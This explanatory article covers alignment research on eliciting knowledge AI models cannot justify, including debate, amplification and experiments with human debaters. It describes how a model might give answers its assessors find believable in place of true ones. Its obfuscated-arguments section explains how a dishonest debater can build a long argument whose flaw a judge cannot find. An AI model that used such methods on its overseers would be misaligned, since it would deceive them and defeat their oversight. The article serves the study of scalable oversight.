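# Eliciting knowledge that AI models use but cannot justify

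## What it means for a model to know something it cannot justify

Eliciting knowledge from AI models is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers train a model with an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit the data. A trained model can predict very well using patterns that no programmer wrote and nobody can identify by inspecting the weights, and some of those patterns amount to knowledge that people do not have. The problem is how to get a truthful report of that knowledge when the person asking cannot check the report and the only argument the model can give is that the pattern has worked before. Some researchers would extend methods in which models argue or reason in front of a person. Others would give that person a readable account of what can be learned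 from the data, or train the model to report its knowledge directly. Still others would let models act only on what people understand.

Human experts are in a similar position when they rely on intuition. In *Inaccessible Information*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) gives the examples of sensing that Alice dislikes you, suspecting that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, and having a hunch about which of two card towers is steadier. Someone defending such a judgement could say little except that it belongs to a large body of intuitions, built up over a long time, with "a good predictive track record". Scientific theories can be like this too, since the only reason to believe one may be that it has predicted well. But theories worry Christiano less because they are usually very simple. Intuitions are complicated, and machine learning already does something close to picking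 whichever complicated set of intuitions best fits the data.

Philosophers discuss such cases as tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Work on AI models mostly does not engage with that debate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that no philosophical theory of knowledge is universally accepted, uses "knowledge" in its everyday sense, and represents a system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings.

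### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, a report on experiments with human debaters, starts from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about implications, as in logic and computation. The other is learning and generalising from data, as in pattern matching or Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence comes in).

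When reasoning is laid out in steps, as in a mathematical proof, a reader can check each step without knowing how the prover found it. Knowledge that comes from data may come without such steps. Beth Barnes gave an example from physics in an interview with Filan (2021). Someone who has worked through many mechanics problems may have found that using conservation of energy gives the right answer more often than adding up the forces. They have no derivation of this and know only that it worked better when they tried both. Someone who has worked through other problems may report the opposite, and the only evidence either can offer is their past attempts.

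Most expertise mixes explicit argument with trust built on experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert's concepts keep the argument short, and the expert may trust them because of experience rather than any derivation from simpler principles. If a layperson asks for the concepts to be unpacked, the argument either grows very long or ends at something the expert relies on because it has always worked. The hypothesis is therefore better at classifying the reasons for a belief than the belief as a whole. Barnes and Christiano also find it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows is supported by some argument, perhaps an enormous one, whose individual steps people could follow.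 How much of a model's knowledge lacks such an argument is an empirical question.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suspect that the important part of a model's advantage over people is what it has learned from data. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that physics allows. If the thesis is true, no AI system is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about which cases nature produces. This argument covers only worst cases, and on ordinary ones a model could still outdo a person by carrying out more steps with fewer mistakes, so a computational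 advantage may matter a good deal in practice. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect that much of what models know and people don't will have come from data.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

The information a person can get from a model depends on what training can reward. Christiano calls information accessible if a person can get it through one of two mechanisms.

- **Direct checking.** A person can verify the information, given other accessible information. This is a matter of degree, and for simplicity one possible test at any point in the training process is enough.
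- **Transfer.** The simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this information, without anyone having trained it to.

The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under checking and transfer. This set contains the facts people can check outright, plus any that can be reached from them by repeated checking and transfer, in any combination. All other facts are inaccessible.

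Christiano illustrates the distinction with ten pairs of questions. Most pairs combine a question about what someone can observe with one about the underlying facts, such as what a financial statement shows and how much money its owner really has; what appears on a computer screen and whether an intruder controls the computer; or whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. The first pair, "What will Alice say?" and "What is Alice thinking?", is the easiest to use to explain both mechanisms.

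Anyone can check a prediction of what Alice will say by waiting for her to speak. An experimenter can also test some conditional predictions by randomly varying what Alice hears and comparing her responses, but can't test conditions that nobody can create. Predictions of Alice's thoughts can't be checked in these ways, because asking her only produces more speech. Transfer is also harder to get for thoughts than for speech, it seems. A model that has learned to predict the next day may also be able to predict the next month, for instance if the simplest way to do the short-range task is a simulation that can run for longer. Christiano considers this kind of transfer dicey and leaves open whether long-range predictions are accessible at all. A good predictor of Alice's speech probably contains some representation of what she is thinking, because her thoughts explain her words, but it can predict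 the words without turning that representation into a description that a person could read. The simplest predictor will not include the extra machinery needed to produce that description, the "last mile", so Alice's thoughts stay inaccessible even though the model has already done almost all the work of inferring them.

Transfer makes a fact accessible only if the model's answers about it are correct. If a model learns some astronomy and then outputs that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, Neptune's weight has not become accessible. A fact can therefore meet the definition of accessible without anyone being able to tell, because correct transfer may look just like bad transfer when nobody can check the answers.

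Whether something is inaccessible also depends on who is asking and what instruments they have. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet remained a hidden variable until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. An AI system may know more than its users because it has more observations, as Galle did, but it may also know more with exactly the same observations. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser range measurements to an operator, and the drone's own model infers the size and distance of nearby objects. More data would not help the operator, who already receives every measurement but cannot interpret them.

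### Why training may not produce honest reports

Christiano compares models to explain why it is hard to train a model to report what it knows. Let M be a model that answers only questions about accessible facts, such as what Alice will say next. M* uses all of M's machinery and also explains what is going on in Alice's head. The trainers want M*, but by the definition of inaccessibility it is at least somewhat more complex than M. Training that just favours the simplest accurate predictor will therefore settle on M.

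The trainers can easily tell M from M* because M does not produce coherent accounts of Alice's inner life. They can use a loss function L(x, y), which scores answer y to question x and which training tries to minimize. The assessor who judges the answers is a person, or a model that imitates or helps that person. The loss is low for correct answers where the assessor can check them, and for plausible, consistent answers where the assessor cannot. M therefore has a high loss and M* has a low one.

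But a third model also does well. It follows what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which on input x gives the answer y that minimizes L(x, y). In effect, this model answers "Which answer would the assessor find most believable?" instead of "Is Alice actually happy?" The trainers compute the loss themselves, so the substitute question is about an accessible fact, and M's existing machinery can answer it. If M represents the world and its own training process accurately enough, the instrumental policy gets at least as low a loss as M*. Where the assessor can check, the true answer has the lowest loss and the policy gives it, so testing on checkable questions cannot expose the policy.

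An essay titled *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restates the argument with planets. Imagine a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, where researchers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and find that it predicts many days ahead. They want it to state the law behind the motion, but they cannot reward a correct statement because they do not know the law themselves. They can reward accurate predictions together with a short, plausible description, but this gives them a model that is good at writing short, plausible descriptions. One reader objected beneath the essay that ancient astronomers also predicted positions in the sky without Newton, so the network need not contain his laws. The objection is fair and applies beyond this example, because accurate prediction alone does not establish that a model knows the particular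 thing a person hopes to elicit.

If the two policies scored exactly the same, the outcome would depend on which one training finds more easily. The instrumental policy has an advantage here because its description is shorter, since it only has to specify a substitution, whereas M* needs new machinery to translate what it represents into words. M* can also score worse, because the truth can look wrong to the assessor. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The real reason is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days, but the assessor may well prefer the false explanation that he refuses it in cold weather. Honest answers also score worse wherever the training labels contain mistakes, as Barnes pointed out to Filan, because a model that reasons about how its trainers score will reproduce the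 mistakes, while a model that honestly describes the world will not.

The instrumental policy, however, seems to involve unnecessary computation, because it works out what is true and then what to say, when it could report the truth directly. Christiano raises the possibility of exploiting this difference but sees no clear way to do so, because training relies on a preference for simple models, and replacing it with a preference for fast ones would reduce performance. The difference may be small anyway, since an honest model also has to choose which true statements to make, how precisely and with what caveats, and for that it needs some idea of what the person asking wants to hear. A weak model might predict the assessor too poorly for the instrumental policy to be worthwhile, in which case the problem would get worse as models improve.

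Friedl and colleagues have since proved a formal version of the argument. They call a system robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every shift in its environment. They show that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluation mechanism instead of an honest one, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. For those three quantities, the true answer is also the one the evaluator would mark as correct. The two can differ on whether the sun was shining, because the reports leave this out and the developers have no measurement to grade against. The theorem shows only that strategies that depend on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system. It does not establish how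 often training would go wrong, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals.

The *Reply* treats Christiano's argument as an objection to the whole practice of searching for models by their outputs, and recommends that researchers inspect or design a model's reasoning instead. Christiano replied beneath the essay that the success of design in other fields is a reason for hope, but that in AI design is, for now, "being badly outperformed by search".

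### Why hidden knowledge matters for safety

A model may leave out what it knows about its own proposals. Barnes and Christiano want models to "honestly tell us everything they know". More concretely, they want a model that recommends a plan because it expects particular consequences to tell people what those consequences are. They are concerned with harm from misalignment rather than incompetence, where the model can foresee both what a dangerous action will lead to and that people will dislike it. An assessor who knew everything the model knew would foresee this too and could train the model not to propose such plans, but one who knows less has to judge a plan by how it sounds.

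A plan can also produce a visible gain while doing harm that people do not see. Christiano's examples include leaking critical information, alienating an important ally and going into debt. Someone who judges the plan by next month's bank statement would approve of it, and a rival who understood this could deliberately offer such plans. People cannot avoid the problem by caring only about what they can check, because they want things to be going well, not merely to see smiling faces on a camera. Telling models to ignore whatever they cannot explain may also put people at a disadvantage to competitors whose models use such knowledge.

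Barnes told Filan that access to everything a model knows seems sufficient for catching deception, since one could ask the model whether it was deceiving anyone. She thought it less clear that such access is necessary. She also noted that it would not prevent accidents caused by ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it does not know what a cliff is.

### Amplification and debate

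Two training methods from 2018 were designed to let people supervise models more capable than themselves, and most later proposals either build on these methods or try to address their limits.

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of a model, and then training a new model on the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person can't judge the designs at a glance, but can ask copies of the current model about construction costs, how well each design serves particular groups, and possible risks, and then weigh the answers. A new version of the model learns to give in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. The cycle then repeats with copies of the improved model. At the start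 the model answers at random and the person does everything; later the person mostly coordinates. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The experiments covered five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a graph with 64 points, and used a hard-coded program in place of the person. The model learned all five almost as fast as it did from correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. So the cycle can be stable and efficient. The experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real questions in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

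*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two models, usually copies of the same one. Both see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this exchange, not all the other considerations about beaches, prices and climate, but if both debaters have picked the strongest points available, the exchange is evidence about which answer is better overall. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Under perfect play, a judge who can do only quick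 calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games, whereas a judge who inspects a single answer with its supporting evidence reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly. In their one experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed and revealed six of its pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, against 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. After training, the developer can ask a model for its opening answer without running a debate.

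One of their examples shows how much reasoning a debate can compress. Alice says how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way and Bob objects again. After enough rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests that number.

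In principle the same procedure could settle the dispute about energy and forces. A debater would state how well its preferred method did on each half of the training data, and the opponent would challenge whichever figure was false. Barnes explained to Filan why this fails in practice. The debaters do not remember how the method did on each example, because an efficient learner discards that record and keeps only the resulting habit. Rechecking all the data whenever such a claim comes up would take far too much computation. Irving and colleagues had already worried about arguments that depend on concepts which the judge cannot understand and nobody can formalise. Amplification has a related weakness. The new model need not copy the decomposition that produced its training data. It may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, and so rely on information that never appeared as the answer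 to any subquestion. Christiano expected amplification to run into inaccessible knowledge eventually, and did not think that either debate or amplification was likely to be enough on its own.

Long explicit arguments also cause problems, because a dishonest debater can build one with a flaw that neither side can find. Mainly for this reason, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2025 that theory does not predict that debate will converge even to approximate honesty. For knowledge that comes from data, Barnes and Christiano looked to a different approach called learning the prior, which tries to put what a model would learn from the data into a form that people can judge and use.

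## The view that argument can reach this knowledge

Supporters of debate need only claim that a model's intuitions can be backed by an argument whose every step a person could follow, even if the whole argument is very long. Barnes and Christiano hoped that a model's own concepts would act as a compressed version of such an argument. Two debaters would then spell out only the parts they disagreed about, in language the judge understands.

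The game of Go gives some reason to think this could work. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, and nobody can work through them all. But a single game between two strong players is evidence about the opening, and an amateur can judge that game by counting the score. Irving and colleagues think of debate in the same way. The full reason for an answer is the tree of all relevant points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. The path is informative because the opponent chooses it to win. If a capable opponent attacks the weakest claim it can find in an argument, and that claim turns out to be true, the other claims are probably true too.

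Most long arguments are long because they branch, so following only one branch shortens them greatly. Debaters can also shorten a single long chain of steps by halving it repeatedly, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. Twenty halvings reduce a chain of a million steps to about one step.

The judge may not even need to understand every word. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they go on until they disagree about a single inference. That inference might be that the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows from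 the premises. Alice can't then dispute a premise, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they thought only experiments could show whether people judge such steps reliably.

Knowledge that rests on many weak pieces of evidence is harder to fit into this scheme. One debater could summarise the evidence and state a confidence for each piece, and the opponent could then attack any figure that is too high. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may find their own intuitions opaque because they discard their reasoning once they have finished with it and have never been under pressure to keep it. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so she said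 one might hope that a model trained this way would keep its reasons in a form it can explain.

### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues reach their PSPACE result by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one model presents evidence x and nobody replies, the judge computes H(q, x), which is enough to solve the problems in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the first debater wins only if some x holds up against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.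 One such problem is predicting where a simulation will end up after exponentially many steps.

The judge in such a debate must be able to read a complete description of the simulation's state at any one moment. If the description is too long to read, a dishonest debater can describe the state loosely and change what the description means depending on which half of the simulation the opponent disputes. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's 2019 work with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed a remedy they call cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

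In the simulation, the honest debater can ask a copy for any single bit of the state at any moment. If the copies give the same answers, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to a complete record, though one that nobody could write down, and the honest debater can find the step where it goes wrong. If the answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. According to *Writeup*, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. The formal definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the copies to answer independently, without communicating.

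More recent theory has made the judge's task look even lighter. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of the judge's own computation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. This covers every problem that debate can efficiently decide, and for an input of a million bits the total is around 20. (They call this procedure cross-examination too, although nobody questions a saved copy.)

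The PSPACE, NEXP and 20-bit results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who will find a flaw if there is one. Researchers hoped that real models could use their learned concepts to find flaws in arguments that would be exponentially large if written out for a person.

### Debates between people

OpenAI's team tested the game on people because no model could yet argue well enough. Two team members or contractors who understood a physics question debated it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means they liked. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team aimed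 for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

Barnes and colleagues set aside the clearest cases of knowledge without an argument before their debates began, which limits what the experiments can show about intuitive knowledge. They wanted debaters to be able to answer by understanding the problem, and tried to avoid questions that debaters could answer only from observation. One question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused difficulty. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team said that it did not expect or require debate to work when a debater could offer only empirical evidence.

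In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts and tended to rush. The team then tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. For instance, one debater who was asked to imagine an iceberg of uneven density replied by asking what "density varying" meant and added a new question.

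For later debates, the team recruited judges through another site, Positly, and screened them. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and miss at least one question on a physics quiz much easier than the debates. This selected people who paid attention but would still find the physics hard.

The team repeatedly looked for tricks that let the dishonest side win, then changed the rules to stop them. By the end of 2020 it had added the following rules.

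| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| A debater avoids questions and steers away from weak points. | Both sides list separate claims and object to each other's. The next round covers a single disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. |
| Each claim is true, but together they suggest something false. | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support, and a debater can dispute that too. |
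| A claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false. | The judge decides which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. |
| A debater uses a word in two senses. | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater. |
| A debater keeps returning to the same point so that the debate never ends. | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a small part of the debater's score. |
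| Overconfident debaters win most rounds. | Debaters state probabilities, and the scores penalise confident mistakes heavily. |
| A debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false. | When judging the second claim, the debater takes the opponent's answer to the first as given. |
| The physics question is itself vague. | Someone who hasn't seen the debate explains what the question means. |

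The iceberg debates show why the team needed cross-examination. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which displace no more than before. Whichever part of the argument the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning that protected it. With cross-examination, the opponent first asks an earlier copy of the debater which meaning was intended, then attacks the part that is false under that meaning. People can't be copied, so the team had to approximate this. Debaters could replay a debate from the point where an unexpected answer became relevant, or a teammate who had seen only the early rounds could answer instead.

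Commitment also mattered in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, where the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit at the start.

The charge for choosing a topic works because the debaters know more than the judge about where the mistakes are. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater can keep paying to pursue a real mistake and win the money back when the mistake comes to light. A dishonest debater who keeps paying to attack a sound argument never recovers the money. The new scoring rule discourages debaters from exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the new rule, the dishonest debater earns very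 little from those wins and loses heavily in the remaining 2% of cases.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which was closer to trying the game out and changing its rules. The work is better evidence about which tricks succeed than about how often judges get the right answer. Language models have since played a version of the game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained by debate on mathematics tasks exploited the judge's errors less than a model trained directly on the judge's scores. But Barnes and colleagues were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and chose physics puzzles to study less formal reasoning.

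### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules solved a problem that had appeared in 2019. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than another. The dishonest side used an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

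Barnes and Christiano later found that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a great many steps, only a few of which are flawed. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

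To build one, a debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should also help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends this claim in the same way, and so on. They may eventually reach a claim that is true. Otherwise they collect many false but plausible assumptions, from which they can easily argue for a false answer.

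Formal logic makes the procedure exact. Suppose that F is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. They choose a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and make two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, meaning "if A, then F"

The two claims together imply F, which is false, so at least one of them is false. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, claim (1) is false and claim (2) is true, and if A is true, the reverse holds. Exactly one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to know whether A is true to tell which one.

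In the next round, the dishonest debater defends both claims with two more statements, B and C, each also 50% likely to be true:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims (1.1) and (1.2) together prove A, and claims (2.1) and (2.2) together prove A ⇒ F, so the argument is still valid. Again exactly one claim is false:

| A | Statement that decides | False claim |
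|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |

Each row has a 25% probability. The debater can keep splitting claims indefinitely, because a true claim always splits into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

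A debate that follows one path does even worse. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half of the range contained the error, because he could count the primes in both. Here the honest debater has to guess in every round, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends at a true claim, and the judge hears one side call it certain and the other call it 99.9% likely.

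Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. The honest debater says that it has smaller factors, cites a standard test showing that it is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts, a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma makes the test correct. The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors, chooses a number X, and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which. If they could, they could narrow the range repeatedly until they had factored RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the proof's two parts must be wrong, although they can't say which.

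Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments are too easy to tell apart. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore a good reason to believe it, while failing to find the factors is no reason to think there are none. A judge could learn to reject arguments that depend on a problem everyone knows to be hard. Other cases are less clear, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

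### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct, for every physics question they were studying, an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. They considered two possible signs of dishonesty, but both can also appear in honest arguments. The first is that the argument does not reflect how the debater actually reached the conclusion. Someone who honestly solved a problem with a shortcut that feels right has to justify the shortcut to the judge or replace it with a longer argument that they never used. The second is that the argument is long and a single mistake can ruin it. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably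 too much to ask.

The two kinds of debate therefore look very similar to the judge. In both, one side presents a long argument and says it is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct in an honest argument, and almost every step is correct in an obfuscated one.

An honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. That worked for the proof about RSA-2048, because the judge could see why such a proof is easy to check. In other cases the debater may know only from experience that a mistake would have been found. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an obfuscated argument a bit fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable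 argument looks like. The judge has no such experience in either field, and the debater has no further argument to offer. A reader commenting on the 2020 report suggested that the honest side could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but feared the debater would then have to defend a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that one approach is messy and another clean.

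The judge could refuse to trust any argument of this kind, but then a dishonest debater could block a true answer by claiming that the argument for it contains a mistake. Barnes told Filan that she worried about this as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal a flaw. An argument can meet this condition by being small or by failing only if many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a false conclusion required 100 of an argument's 1,024 claims to be false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 87% of the time.

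Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, hands over a single written proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time with the help of random choices. The proof must be short enough to write out in full, and debaters who can do that have little need for a debate, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can toss coins, so realistic limits on the debaters reduce the guarantee almost to what a judge could achieve by inspecting one answer and its evidence. A model can still usefully write and check arguments that are far too long for a person, but Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments too large or too fragile to verify in this way.

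It is less certain how common the problem would be in practice. Irving and colleagues had already noted that perfect play might be beyond any real debater. Barnes and Christiano added the claim that people can construct such cases in ordinary language without making the judge suspicious. Barnes admitted to Filan that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could generally produce them. Barnes also told a reader that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes in the arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) nevertheless names the problem as the main way in which debate could fail to give the intended answers, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the search for a solution as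 active research. One proposed solution is the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which one model estimates how likely the other's claims are to be true.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has a similar weakness, even though it has no dishonest debater. Barnes explained in a comment that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that the model does not know how to answer. Irving and colleagues consider debate and amplification closely related, since both explore a tree of questions too large to read and both can in theory solve problems in PSPACE.

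RSA-2048 also illustrates this. Suppose someone wants to know whether it has smaller factors and divides the possible factors into a million ranges. For almost every range, "there is no factor here" is true, and the model has no way to identify the exceptions. If it gives the most likely answer each time, it will answer that no range contains a factor, and the combined answer will be false, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Barnes worries that people can't always distinguish a tree like this from one with well-chosen subquestions and a correct answer without unpacking the whole tree, which amplification was meant to avoid.

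Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or they could find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without defending it again in each debate, which is the aim of learning the prior. In the discussion beneath the 2020 report, Barnes wrote that debate "probably doesn't work very well" for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning.

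## Newer debate protocols and what they assume

The early theory of debate allowed debaters unlimited computing power, and the honest side might need it to win. Researchers at Google DeepMind and AISI have since reworked the theory for debaters with realistic computing power. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) requires a model to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Prover-estimator debate (2025) lets most of the argument stay unwritten, but it can establish a true answer only if the argument for that answer tolerates small errors.

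### Doubly-efficient debate

Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to discard any with clear methodological flaws. No formula defines a clear flaw, so applying this rule takes human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people. The judge gets answers from human raters, so only the judge's questions use human time.

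In the basic protocol, as in the one behind the 20-bit result, the judge checks only the step that the second debater disputes. The first debater writes down its work on the task itself, including each human judgement it predicts, and the judge asks a person at most one question.

If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so in a fuller version the first debater predicts the probability of a "yes". If the opponent challenges the prediction, the judge tests it by asking the question several times.

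Debate uses a second debater because human judgement is a black box. Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check enormous computations by questioning a single powerful prover, but the main ones fail when the computation consults a black box, or oracle. Having two provers compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle.

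The honest debater must be able to write out a full record of its reasoning. For a legal contract, this means reasoning about every passage in enough detail that a patient expert could check all of it, even though the judge will look at only one step. A model that knows a clause is risky because similar clauses have caused trouble before may have no such reasoning to write down.

### Why a short computation can need an impossibly long argument

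*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers whether such a record must exist. Human judgement and the model's processing are both computations, so the extended Church–Turing thesis implies that the human-judgeable version of an argument is at most polynomially longer than the model's own. That can still be far too long, since squaring the length would turn a computation of a million steps into an argument of a trillion. In the essay's most troubling case, the model has learned a fast heuristic in training, and an argument that a person could judge would need about as many steps as there are items in the training dataset.

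The essay adds a second oracle to represent the debaters' learned heuristics. This oracle answers some questions that people cannot, and it can return "I don't know". A known procedure expands each of its answers into a longer series of steps that people can judge. Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 more. The fully expanded argument would have a million steps, but the debaters could write the first 1,000 and expand only the disputed one, for a total of about 2,000.

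This shortcut fails against an obfuscated argument. If the dishonest debater chooses steps for which the heuristics return "I don't know" and answers one of them falsely, the opponent may have to expand all 1,000 steps.

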